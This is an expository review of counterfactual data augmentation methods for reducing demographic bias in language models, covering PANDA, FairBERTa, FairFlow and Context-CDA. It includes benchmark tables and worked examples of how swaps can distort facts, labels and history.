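In one passage, the narrator is about to turn eleven and can "rival most boys my age". The word chosen for rewriting is "eleven", and the target age group is adults aged 18 to 44. The crowdworker changed "eleven" to "eighteen" but left "boys" alone. The trained model was more thorough here, changing "eleven" to "twenty" and "boys" to "men".

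To rewrite a whole corpus, a program treats each passage as follows:

1. It finds every word in the passage that appears in a dictionary of demographic terms.
2. It pairs each of these words with every other group of the same kind. For example, "lady" gets two pairs, one with "man" and one with "non-binary".
3. It picks one pair at random, with equal chances for all.
4. The model rewrites the passage for that pair, and the new version replaces the original.

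The program still needs a word list to find the words to change. The model works out what else in the passage has to change.

Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) uses a coin toss to leave half of the text unchanged, but this procedure does not. Suppose that every passage about an engineer mentions one person, who is a man in 90% of the passages and a woman in 10%. Each man becomes a woman or a non-binary person with equal chances, and each woman becomes a man or a non-binary person. Afterwards 45% of the engineers are women, 5% are men and 50% are non-binary or of unstated gender, so the imbalance between men and women has reversed. Qian and colleagues, however, used passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which often mention several people, and the program changes only one person per passage. Much of the original pattern therefore remains and offsets the reversal. The net effect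 depends on how many people a typical passage mentions.

Qian and colleagues compared how closely the model and two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint, matched rewrites by people. The model scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures the overlap in short runs of words on a scale up to 100, while AugLy scored 80.6 and TextFlint 72.3. Turning the output into the human version would take about 5 word changes for the model, 8 for AugLy and 9 for TextFlint. One test sentence begins "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek". The model wrote "his friends cheek", AugLy wrote "him friends cheek", and TextFlint changed nothing.

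All three BLEU scores are high because most words in a passage stay the same. The comparison probably also favours the model, which was trained on rewrites written to the same instructions. The comparison shows that the model imitates crowdworkers well, but not whether their rewrites match what a fairer corpus would contain.

### A language model trained on rewritten text

Qian and colleagues used the rewriting model to alter a corpus far too large for people to rewrite, the 160 gigabytes of text used to train the 2019 language model RoBERTa. If a token averages four characters, the corpus contains over 150 million passages, about 1,600 for each human rewrite. To save time and memory, the program always outputs the word with the highest probability under the model. It therefore tends to supply the most typical name where different crowdworkers would have chosen different ones.

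They trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text, and a smaller-scale version on a rewritten 16-gigabyte subset of books and Wikipedia. They compared each with a RoBERTa model trained on the same amount of original text, using three tests:

- **HolisticBias** puts descriptions of people into template sentences and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the results. The score is the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two ages, for which the probabilities differ significantly.
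- **WEAT/SEAT** extends the kind of association test that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used, with its career and family words, to whole sentences. The score is the percentage of tests that find a significant association.
- **CrowS-Pairs** presents two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal.

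On the first two tests, lower scores are better.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
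| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT/SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Every gender score improves at both sizes, but the amount varies a lot. The HolisticBias score for gender falls by 45% with the small corpus and by only 12% with the large one. The reason is unclear. The larger models were trained for longer and on more kinds of text. Qian and colleagues also used the original 2019 model as the 160GB RoBERTa instead of training their own, so the 16GB comparison is cleaner.

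Some scores for race and age, however, get worse. On CrowS-Pairs, the age score goes from almost perfect to 63.2 at 16GB, and the race score worsens at 160GB. The HolisticBias score for age also worsens at 160GB. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because writers express it in so many ways, including arithmetic such as "I was born 25 years ago". They also note that other researchers have found faulty items in CrowS-Pairs, but this also applies to the gender scores that improved on the same test. The scores may also be worse because race and age each made up only about 15% of the human examples, so the rewriting model had less to learn from.

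FairBERTa lost no accuracy on ordinary tasks. Averaged over six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, FairBERTa and RoBERTa both scored 83.3 with the small corpus. With the large corpus, FairBERTa scored 84.7 and RoBERTa scored 84.3.

Qian and colleagues also used the rewriting model at a later stage, on the labelled examples that teach a finished language model a particular task. To measure the effect they defined the fairscore of a classifier $f$ on a test set $X$:

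$$F(f, X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten version of $x$. It is the share of answers that change when the people in the text change, so lower is better. Rewriting the task examples lowered the average fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23% for the large RoBERTa and from 3.57% to 3.19% for the large FairBERTa. Average accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points across the four models. On the smallest task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the fairscore never improved and in three of the four models it got worse.

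The fairscore is partly circular because the same rewriting model produces both the training text and the test text. A classifier trained on that model's output also learns its patterns, such as the names it uses most often. Some of the gain may come from learning these patterns rather than from making predictions that don't depend on gender or race.

### Pairs without people

Human rewrites are expensive, and a project in another language would have to collect its own. In their 2023 paper, Tokpo and Calders therefore generate the pairs automatically, by making dictionary swaps and then repairing them. Their program works in five steps:

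1. It swaps gendered words and names using Hall Maudslay and colleagues' lists.
2. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that someone has replaced in a text, marks words that look out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Science".
3. BART fills each gap with a word that suits the context.
4. A classifier discards any passage that still seems to have its original gender.
5. A second copy of BART learns to turn the originals into the repaired versions. During this training, a further classifier penalises outputs whose gender has not changed.

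The repair is essential. When Tokpo and Calders trained the generator on raw dictionary swaps, without the repair or the penalty, it changed the gender of only about half of the biographies. They used its output to train a program that predicts whether someone works in a male-dominated or female-dominated occupation. The gap between men and women in the program's rate of correct positive predictions was 0.162, worse than the 0.105 without augmentation. With the full method the gap fell to 0.043, about the same as with plain dictionary swaps (0.045). On online comments labelled for toxicity, dictionary swaps did better than the full method, with a gap of 0.021 against 0.039.

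BART, rather than a person, fills the gaps, using words that are probable in context given the text it was trained on. In one biography, Amy has a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing. The dictionary changed "Amy" to "Frank" and both instances of "Bachelor" to "Spinster." The trained generator restored the Bachelor of Science but changed the nursing degree to a Master of Nursing. The resulting sentence is grammatical and fluent, but no evidence supports the higher degree.

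In *FairFlow* (2024), Tokpo and Calders remove the need for a handmade dictionary as well. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". A classifier learns to distinguish the two words' vectors in Wikipedia text, and the program then collects the other words that the classifier assigns to one side with high confidence.

To find a partner for each word, they train a reversible function $T$, which turns a word's vector $z$ into another vector of the same length. Training pushes the information about gender into the first $k$ numbers of the new vector, by making words of the same gender agree there. Write $T(z) = (g, r)$, with $g$ for those $k$ numbers and $r$ for the rest. The partner of a masculine word is then the word that corresponds to

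$$z' = T^{-1}(\bar{g}_{\text{fem}}, r),$$

where $\bar{g}_{\text{fem}}$ is the average of $g$ over feminine words. In other words, the program replaces the gender part, keeps everything else and runs the function backwards. The repair and the training of a generator follow much as before.

Many of the resulting pairs are obvious, such as "king" and "queen" or "nephew" and "niece". But the published list also pairs "handsome" with "beautiful", "Jesus" with "Mary" and "human" with "female". Pairing "human" with "female" makes sense only if "human" means a man, an assumption the program learned from how Wikipedia and similar texts use the word. Rewriting a corpus with this pair would repeat that assumption, an old fault of male authorship, in the text meant to correct it.

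FairFlow's text is more fluent than text from dictionary swaps. Tokpo and Calders measure fluency by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average of $-\ln p$ over the words in a text, where $p$ is the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to each word. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

| Method | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Gender gap, biographies | Gender gap, comments |
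|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| Dictionary swaps | 43.5 | 76.4 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| FairFlow, handmade dictionary | 42.8 | 65.8 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| FairFlow, automatic dictionary | 39.9 | 64.0 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

The gender gap is again the difference in correct positive predictions. The fully automatic version does about as well as dictionary swaps on the biographies and worse on the comments, so better grammar does not by itself make a classifier fairer.

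The automatic version is also more predictable than people's original text. Tokpo and Calders had noticed many mistakes in the comments, so part of the difference there is probably due to the model correcting spelling and grammar. But a repair step that replaces improbable words will also tend to remove unusual wording that the writer intended, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a corpus with more kinds of voices.

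Any method that uses a model to correct unlikely words carries a related risk. Swaps are meant to create combinations that are rare in the original corpus, so a model trained on that corpus may mark some of them as unlikely. Tokpo and Calders check that the gender of the passage has changed, and for over 98% of the biographies it has. This check would not detect whether the correction had made a woman's job or achievements more conventional.

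### A larger model adds context

General-purpose language models can now rewrite a passage on request, and Tokpo and Calders tried this for *FairFlow*. ChatGPT did well, though it tended to skip the names of public figures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model from Meta, was less reliable. It changed the winner of the Miss Earth pageant into "Mister Hero", and when asked to replace Catholicism with Islam, it rewrote a conversion from Orthodoxy as one "from Islam to Islam".

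Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) use the same Llama model differently in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. In their method, Context-CDA, a word list is used to swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, and Llama then rephrases each swapped sentence with more context around it. This addresses a known problem with CDA, which is that further training on stiff, swapped sentences makes a model worse at ordinary language.

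Some of Llama's output may be too complex for the small model that is to learn from it, so Parihar and colleagues filter it by semantic entropy. They sample several rephrasings of a sentence and group those that mean the same thing, which they take to be the case when each implies the other. With $C$ as the set of groups and $p(C_j \mid x)$ as the total probability of the rephrasings in group $j$, the score for a sentence $x$ is

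$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_j \mid x).$$

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the score is 0. If they split into four equally probable meanings, the score is $\log 4$, about 1.39. The 30% of sentences with the highest scores are dropped, which risks losing valuable complex sentences.

They tested the method on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, in which a model chooses among a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless continuation. In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotyped option above the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one, so higher is better.

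| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA mainly helps preserve language ability. BERT's language score fell by over 11 points with plain CDA but only about 1 with Context-CDA. The stereotype scores were about a point better than with plain CDA, and both models still preferred the stereotyped option more often than not. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 did slightly worse with added context than with plain CDA, although Parihar and colleagues claim an advantage on every measure of this kind. They report that three other small models, DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3.2-1B, also generally showed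 less stereotyping and better language scores than under plain CDA.

The advantage shrinks when the models are used for tasks such as predicting a person's occupation. In three tests of gender bias on such tasks, BERT did better with Context-CDA than with plain CDA on one and about equally well with both on the other two. GPT-2 did about equally well with both on all three. The 30% cut-off may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Parihar and colleagues chose it by comparing 20%, 30% and 40% on the same benchmarks.

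With Context-CDA, a smaller share of the final text is written by a person than with any of the earlier methods. The journalist's original sentence remains, and Llama writes the context around it. If Llama associates female ministers with different circumstances than male ones, the added context can restore the association that the swap removed. The filter does not guard against this, because it measures only how uncertain the meaning is, and a stereotyped passage can have a clear meaning.

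### What a model changes when nobody tells it what to change

An experiment by Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, gives an idea of what models change when no list or example specifies which words to change. They encode a short biography as a vector, shift the vector from the region where men's biographies lie towards the region of women's, and use a trained model to turn the result back into text. The differences between the two texts reflect what the models have linked to gender.

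One original biography describes a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax who handles "a variety of different issues". Rewritten as "Ms. Wax", the same lawyer practises employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. A stronger shift produces a "Ms. Barry" who works in "all areas of family law", including child custody. Rewriting also often changes "Dr." to "Ms" in biographies of male doctors.

A single example proves little, because turning a vector back into text garbles some details even without a shift. Avitan and colleagues therefore counted words across about 7,000 biographies in each direction and compared the results with text that had been turned into vectors and back without a shift. Changing the subjects from men to women made "domestic" and "maternal" more frequent and "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" less frequent. Changing them from women to men made "developer" more frequent.

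These rewrites nevertheless made a classifier fairer. Avitan and colleagues trained a program to predict people's professions from their biographies. On the original text, its accuracy for men and women in the same profession differed by 14.3 points on average. Adding the rewrites reduced the gap to 12.1 points with the ordinary shift and 10.6 with the stronger one, which produced the most stereotyped text. Overall accuracy fell by less than a point.

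This is probably because each rewrite keeps its original label, here "lawyer", so the classifier learns to disregard family law and child custody along with the pronouns. A language model has no such label to keep its output the same across rewrites. If it trained on the same biographies, it would learn that "family law" tends to follow "Ms."

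## Swaps that change the meaning, the facts or the label

Lu and colleagues define CDA so that the swapped copy of a text keeps the original's answer, which works only if that answer is still right for the copy. When a language model trains on the copies without answers, the copies have to be worth learning from. A swap can get every name, pronoun and word ending right and still produce a copy that has the wrong answer or isn't worth learning from.

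### Bodies

In their review of the early methods, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) warn that blind swapping can produce nonsense, as when "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*: "he has hot flashes because of menopause".

Researchers disagree about whether such sentences are errors. In some PANDA rewrites, crowdworkers changed a person's gender but left the body parts alone, and some of the workers asked about the mismatches. Qian and colleagues kept these passages to include transgender people, though they found few in the samples they looked at. By contrast, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* uses a language model to mark each swapped sentence as valid or invalid, and "The man is pregnant" counts as invalid.

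Some men do give birth, and a check that rejects every sentence about a man giving birth removes them from the corpus. This justifies including some of these sentences, but fewer than swapping produces. If a corpus has 1,000 sentences about women giving birth, counterfactual data substitution (CDS) turns about 500 of them into sentences about men. A fairly authored corpus would presumably contain more accounts by pregnant men than the existing one does, but far fewer than half of all accounts of pregnancy. Those accounts would also describe what it is like to be pregnant as a man, which a swapped sentence cannot.

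A rewrite can also move the pregnancy to another character. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) has a language model rewrite posts about personal conflicts with the sexes changed. In one example from its instructions, a man reports that his sister told his pregnant wife to stop complaining. In the swapped version, the narrator is a pregnant woman with a husband, and her brother tells her to stop complaining. The new story is biologically possible, but the narrator is now the target of the remark instead of a witness to it. If a model then blames the narrator less, her sex may not be the reason.

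In medical text, swapping the patient's gender can also produce an impossible record. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with that of physicians, swaps the gender and keeps all other medical content exactly as written. This works for its example of a 66-year-old man who is short of breath the day after a hip replacement, but it would leave an enlarged prostate in a woman's record. Even when the record is possible, the swap can change the right advice, since a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test and a man usually does not.

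Changing a physical detail to fit a character's swapped gender can also make the text historically inaccurate. *Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) describes a program that swaps the gendered words in whole novels and leaves the rest unchanged. In *The Great Gatsby*, the narrator wipes dried shaving lather from a man's cheek. Draelos manually edited the swapped version to put the lather on the woman's ankle, though she notes that few women shaved their legs in the 1920s.

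### Real people and events

Some researchers would discard many of the PANDA rewrites that changed a fact about the world. *Counter-GAP* (2023), which uses swapped passages to test models for bias, treats a swap as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing a historical person's gender.

Swapping the gender of fictional characters can also falsify history. The narrator of Draelos's swapped *Gatsby* is Nicole Carraway, who was educated at Yale and fought in the First World War. Her great-aunt sent a substitute to the Civil War. Readers of the novel know about the swap and can enjoy the effect, but a model trained on the text would have no indication that Yale admitted no women as undergraduates until 1969, or that the Union drafted only men.

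Draelos suggests that the same program could turn history textbooks into an alternate history with women in charge. This could be a serious problem in a language model's training data. Suppose a textbook says that in 1918 the British Parliament gave the vote to "women over 30", and the swapped copy says "men over 30". A model trained only on these two sentences does best by giving "women" and "men" a probability of 0.5 each, so its predictions no longer show who had been without the vote. Swapping racial terms in a history of Atlantic slavery could similarly make the enslaved people white and their owners Black. Training on both versions would give a model weaker evidence of a connection between slavery and the shortage of writing by Black people from that period.

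People can edit such text in ways that a swap cannot. *CORGI-PM* (2023), a collection of Chinese sentences with edits that reduce gender bias, includes one whose narrator wanted the world at a time when it belonged to men. A swap would make the world belong to women. The editor instead kept the sentence and added that the world should belong to people regardless of sex. This keeps the fact about the past and rejects the norm behind it. Another narrator is sometimes "naughty like a boy". Changing "boy" to "girl" would still associate naughtiness with one sex, so the editor deleted the comparison.

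*CORGI-PM* argues more generally that swapping works poorly on text that expresses gendered attitudes, norms and beliefs. But its alternative requires someone to decide what the text should say, so the editor who added the sentence about the world was, to a small extent, acting as a new author.

### Queen Victoria and King Victor

One passage in PANDA describes Queen Victoria early in her reign. Convention required her, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother, whom she often refused to see. When she complained to Lord Melbourne, her prime minister, that this promised "torment for many years", he said she could avoid it by marrying, which she called a "shocking alternative".

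The crowdworker had to change Victoria into a man, and the rewriting model later received the same task. In both versions, the pronouns are right throughout and "King Victor" has to live with his mother "as an unmarried young man". Nobody had asked for a change to Albert, so a British king of the 1830s is now about to marry a man, and Albert is still preparing for his role as "his husband".

The other error is harder to notice because the sentence is fluent and sounds like an encyclopedia. No convention stopped unmarried young men, let alone kings, from living alone. In the original, "though" contrasts Victoria's rank with the restrictions on her sex, since even as head of state she could not respectably live alone. Melbourne's advice also makes no sense for Victor, because it depends on marriage being the accepted way for a young woman to leave her mother's household.

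The damage to the corpus depends on the method. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, the rewrite replaces the original, so the corpus loses a record of how custom restricted even the most powerful woman in Britain. With CDA, the original remains alongside a copy in which the same custom restricts a man. Together, the two texts support the false conclusion that young unmarried monarchs of either sex had to live with their mothers, and a model trained on both could learn it. Treating the sexes equally in the texts hides how unequally Victorian society treated them.

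Both versions also credit Victor with Victoria's own remarks about torment and marriage. CDA is supposed to change the person written about, not the writer, but this passage quotes that person, so the swap changes who is speaking. A fairly authored corpus would contain more such testimony from women, and here the swap removes some.

Changing everyone in a text at once would have given Victor a wife, but it can still change the meaning. In Draelos's *Pride and Prejudice*, property passes down the female line and Mr Bennet is desperate to see his sons married, so the rules are fictional but consistent, though they still favour one sex. In her *Gatsby*, David Buchanan hopes his newborn son will be a fool, because "that's the best thing a boy can be in this world". Fitzgerald gave this line to a mother speaking of her daughter, as a bitter comment on what the world offered girls. Applied to a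 boy, it describes an injustice that boys did not face.

### Labels that should not carry over

CDA should be good at fixing one fault that Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found in a program that flags toxic comments. The program rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if

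$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text $x$ and each of its swapped versions $x'$, where $f$ is the predicted probability of toxicity and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For these two sentences the difference is 0.96, and both are harmless.

The same test gives the wrong result for "That's so gay", a common insult on internet forums, and "That's so straight", which is not. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the two sentences should not get the same label. CDA copies the label anyway. If the original is "That's so gay", labelled toxic, the classifier also learns that "That's so straight" is toxic, which will rarely matter. If the original is "That's so straight", labelled harmless, the classifier learns that "That's so gay" is harmless too, so treating the two sentences equally leaves the more vulnerable group with less protection.

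Whether a pair is asymmetric can depend on how the label is defined. Qian and colleagues point out that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on groups with less power, while others cover attacks on any group within a protected category such as sex or religion. Under the narrower definition, a hateful comment about women may stop being hate speech when "women" becomes "men". A classifier that correctly changes its answer would then get a worse fairscore, their measure of how often answers change after a swap. They describe the fairscore as a measure of equality, not equity, and advise using it cautiously for hate speech.

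They also cite a 2022 study by Sen and others, in which hate-speech classifiers trained on counterfactually augmented data generalised better to new kinds of text but more often wrongly flagged harmless uses of identity terms. This is only indirect evidence about CDA, because Sen and others studied a different technique with a similar name, in which texts are edited to change their labels. Still, it is a reason to test a classifier on harmless mentions of each group after any augmentation.

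Garg and colleagues' remedy is to ask for equal predictions only where they are likely to be appropriate. They use a method called counterfactual logit pairing, which does not need a label for the swapped copy. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss $J$, so that training minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|.$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability, $\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ is the average over the swapped versions of $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the scores together. One variant applies the penalty only to comments that human raters marked as non-toxic. The rationale is that a harmless comment about one group usually stays harmless about another, whereas an insult may depend on a stereotype about its target.

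This rule of thumb fails on Garg and colleagues' own example when the swap starts from "That's so straight". That sentence is non-toxic, so the penalty applies and pushes its score towards that of "That's so gay". They claim only that most swaps of non-toxic comments are symmetric. That seems plausible, but the exceptions occur mainly in text about the groups that people most often insult.

### Exempting or rejecting doubtful swaps

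The obvious way to avoid factual errors is to leave references to real people unchanged. Lu and colleagues' early rule does this crudely by exempting anyone with a name, including fictional characters. Qian and colleagues suggest entity linking, in which a program identifies which known person, if any, a name refers to. This could leave Queen Victoria unchanged and still swap a fictional Victoria in a novel.

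Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that exempt sentences keep their stereotypes, and a more accurate exemption would not fix this. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men. Many of those men are real people, so a rule that protected every true statement about them would preserve much of the imbalance the swap was supposed to correct. The rule would also fail to protect a general statement such as "Convention required unmarried young women to live with their mothers", because it names nobody.

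A language model can catch some of these cases by judging each swap as a whole. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* has the model reject a story if the swap contradicts it or ruins a conflict that makes sense for only one gender. But the rejected stories are probably the ones where gender matters most, such as a quarrel over whether a wife should take her husband's name. A study that drops them measures how models treat men and women in situations that either could face. In a training corpus, an equivalent rule would leave the most gendered norms as their original writers stated them.

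### Filters that judge by likelihood

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, try to detect asymmetric swaps automatically. They use the language model GPT-2 to calculate the probability $P(x)$ of a sentence and the probability of each version that names a different group. They keep only the versions that are at least as probable as the original:

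$$x_{cf} = \{x' \in \Theta(x) : P(x') \ge P(x)\},$$

where $\Theta(x)$ is the set of all the swapped versions. A post that calls Muslims terrorists should become less probable when "Muslim" changes to "Jew", because the stereotype is about Muslims. The filter would then drop the swap, and the classifier would not have to treat the two versions alike.

The first test used two million posts from the social network Gab, each naming exactly one group. GPT-2 ranked each post among 64 versions that named other groups. The original came first in 2.9% of cases and in the top tenth in 13.9%. Random ranking would give about 1.5% and 10%, so the context revealed the group only slightly more often than chance. Some of this difference may be due to GPT-2 preferring common group names in any context.

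They then trained hate-speech classifiers on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table compares a plain classifier with two that use logit pairing. One applies it only to non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues proposed, and the other uses the likelihood filter. Each gap is the average difference between the predictions for a sentence and its swapped versions. The neutral sentences come from templates such as "You are a [adjective] [group]", where the gap should be small. The meaning of the stereotyped sentences should change with the group, so Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a good classifier to show a larger gap there.

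| Classifier | F1 | Gap, neutral sentences | Gap, stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Pairing, non-hateful posts only | 46.8 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pairing, likelihood filter | 49.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The filter did better than the simpler rule on neutral sentences and reduced accuracy less. But the gap on stereotyped sentences also fell, to 0.04, so the classifier did not keep the distinction the filter was meant to protect. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues say this is partly because stereotyped text is not always hateful.

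A likelihood filter has a more basic problem when the aim is to repair a corpus. It will tend to reject the unusual sentences that swapping is meant to add, because GPT-2 learned what is probable from text with the usual stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues chose GPT-2 for that reason, which is sensible for finding stereotypes in hate speech, but in CDA it carries the same risk as Tokpo and Calders' repair step.

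The filter can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he", and the filter's model assigns a higher probability to the "she" version of every sentence. The filter rejects all 80 "he" copies and accepts all 20 "she" copies. The augmented corpus then has 100 sentences with "she" and 20 with "he", so the share with "she" rises from 80% to 83%. Without the filter, it would fall to 50%. The filter does more harm with CDS, because it blocks every change from "she" to "he" while about half of the 20 "he" sentences become "she" sentences, which raises the share to about 90%.

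Real filters would be less one-sided, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use theirs to choose pairs for a classifier, not to add text to a corpus. But their data suggest that a filter would treat groups unequally. The typical rank of the original post varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of about 15 places out of 65. When the original ranks near the top, few swapped versions are more probable than it, so the filter drops nearly all the swapped versions. The groups whose posts are easiest to predict from a stereotype would therefore tend to get the least correction.

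Draelos offers similar anecdotal evidence. In July 2026 she asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. ChatGPT changed the sex of the narrator's dog but left the "Finnish woman" who makes his bed and cooks his breakfast unchanged. Draelos attributes this to the model's bias against unlikely phrases. That is plausible, but one missed word could also be a random error.

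Tokpo and Calders (2023) come closest to an experiment. Their method left a larger gender gap than plain dictionary swaps on online comments but not on biographies. In a further test on biographies, they trained their generator on swaps without the repair step but still penalised outputs that kept the original gender. The gap rose from 0.043 to 0.097. This seems to favour the repair, but failed swaps may explain the difference, because this version changed the gender of only 66% of the biographies, compared with 99% for the full method.

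Filters based on entropy may be safer. Parihar and colleagues' filter drops the sentences whose rephrasings differ most in meaning, so it can keep an improbable sentence that has one clear meaning. However, if a model's rephrasings vary more for situations that are rare in its training data, this filter will also remove unusual combinations of people and roles.

Nobody appears to have measured directly whether either kind of filter restores the original skew. A fairly simple test would be to make one set of swaps, filter a copy of it, and count how often each group appears with each occupation in the two sets. Training a model on each set would then show whether any difference matters.

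### When factual errors matter

Qian and colleagues deliberately accept false text. They do not think a research corpus has to copy the world as it is, and give the example of a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. But they consider the method unsuitable for some tasks, such as training misinformation detectors, where names and genders have to stay accurate.

Their position is reasonable if the aim is to weaken associations, because an association depends on many sentences. If a corpus has 10,000 swapped sentences about engineers and 100 are absurd, the other 9,900 still weaken the link between engineers and men, and most of the absurd ones probably do too. *Rewriting History* (2025) gives some support. It swapped only the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, and the models' gender bias fell at both model sizes tested. Careful checking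 does not guarantee less bias. The pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* checks its swaps for grammar and factual accuracy, but models trained further on its output did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

The defence is weaker for facts and norms. Nearly half of the sampled rewrites in PANDA changed facts. Thousands of sentences may link engineers with men, but a corpus might describe the living arrangements of unmarried queens in only a few places, so one false copy can be a large share of the model's evidence on the subject. FairBERTa's good results on ordinary language tasks are little reassurance, because those tasks mostly supply the text that a model needs and do not test what it remembers about history.

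Qian and colleagues also weaken every association, harmful or not, because deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective. They acknowledge that people may want to keep some of them. Their method weakens the link between women and nursing, which may help a program judge job applicants fairly. It also weakens the link between women and the campaign for the vote, which makes it harder for a model to learn who had to campaign for the vote and why.

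## What a model learns from a swapped corpus: a worked example

If every swap worked perfectly, with correct grammar, no false facts and a suitable partner for every group word, arithmetic alone would determine what CDA does to a corpus. That includes the faults that better swapping could not remove.

### The averaging formula

Suppose a corpus has $n_m$ texts about men and $n_w$ texts about women. A text's context is everything in it except the group words, so "A wife should obey her husband" and "A husband should obey his wife" have the same context. Let $p(c \mid m)$ be the share of texts about men that have context $c$, and $p(c \mid w)$ the share of texts about women that do.

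After CDA, the texts about men are the $n_m$ originals plus $n_w$ copies of texts that used to be about women. Together, $n_m\,p(c \mid m) + n_w\,p(c \mid w)$ of them have context $c$. The texts about women are the $n_w$ originals plus $n_m$ copies, and the same number of them have context $c$. Both groups therefore end up with

$$p'(c) = \frac{n_m\,p(c \mid m) + n_w\,p(c \mid w)}{n_m + n_w}.$$

This is an average of the two original shares, weighted by how many texts are about each group. CDS gives the same result in expectation. Its coin toss leaves about half the texts about men unchanged and turns about half the texts about women into texts about men, so the numerator and denominator both halve.

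A model that fitted the corpus perfectly would learn exactly these shares. If a fraction $q$ of sentences continue in a certain way and the model gives that continuation probability $p$, its average penalty is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Lu and colleagues measured bias with the same naive swap that they used to make copies, so they expected training on those copies to neutralise the bias completely. The training removed most of the bias in their language model but not all, because real models fit their training text only approximately.

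The averaging does not affect the links among group words. "He" and "his" change together, so a text about a man still uses masculine words throughout. Hall Maudslay and colleagues checked this with 506 analogies that should hold after any correction, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the Gigaword news corpus, untreated embeddings got 9.3% of the analogies wrong, and embeddings trained on swapped text got fewer wrong. The best version of a method that edits the embedding directly got 27.1% wrong, apparently because it had removed some of the words' meaning.

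### One thousand invented sentences

This example uses an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences about marriage, 900 by men and 100 by women. Some say that the person they describe should obey his or her spouse. Another 12 say that wives should keep their own wages, which English law gave to their husbands until 1870.

| Writers | Written about | Sentences | "Should obey" | "Should keep own wages" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
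| Men | Men | 760 | 38 | 0 |
| Men | Women | 140 | 98 | 0 |
| Women | Men | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Women | Women | 60 | 2 | 12 |

Altogether, 40 of the 800 sentences about men (5%) call for obedience, as do 100 of the 200 about women (50%). CDA adds a swapped copy of every sentence. The corpus then has 1,000 sentences about men. The 800 originals include 40 calls for obedience and the 200 copies include 100, for a total of 140, or 14%. The 1,000 sentences about women, 200 originals and 800 copies, also include 140 calls for obedience, so the 45-point gap is gone.

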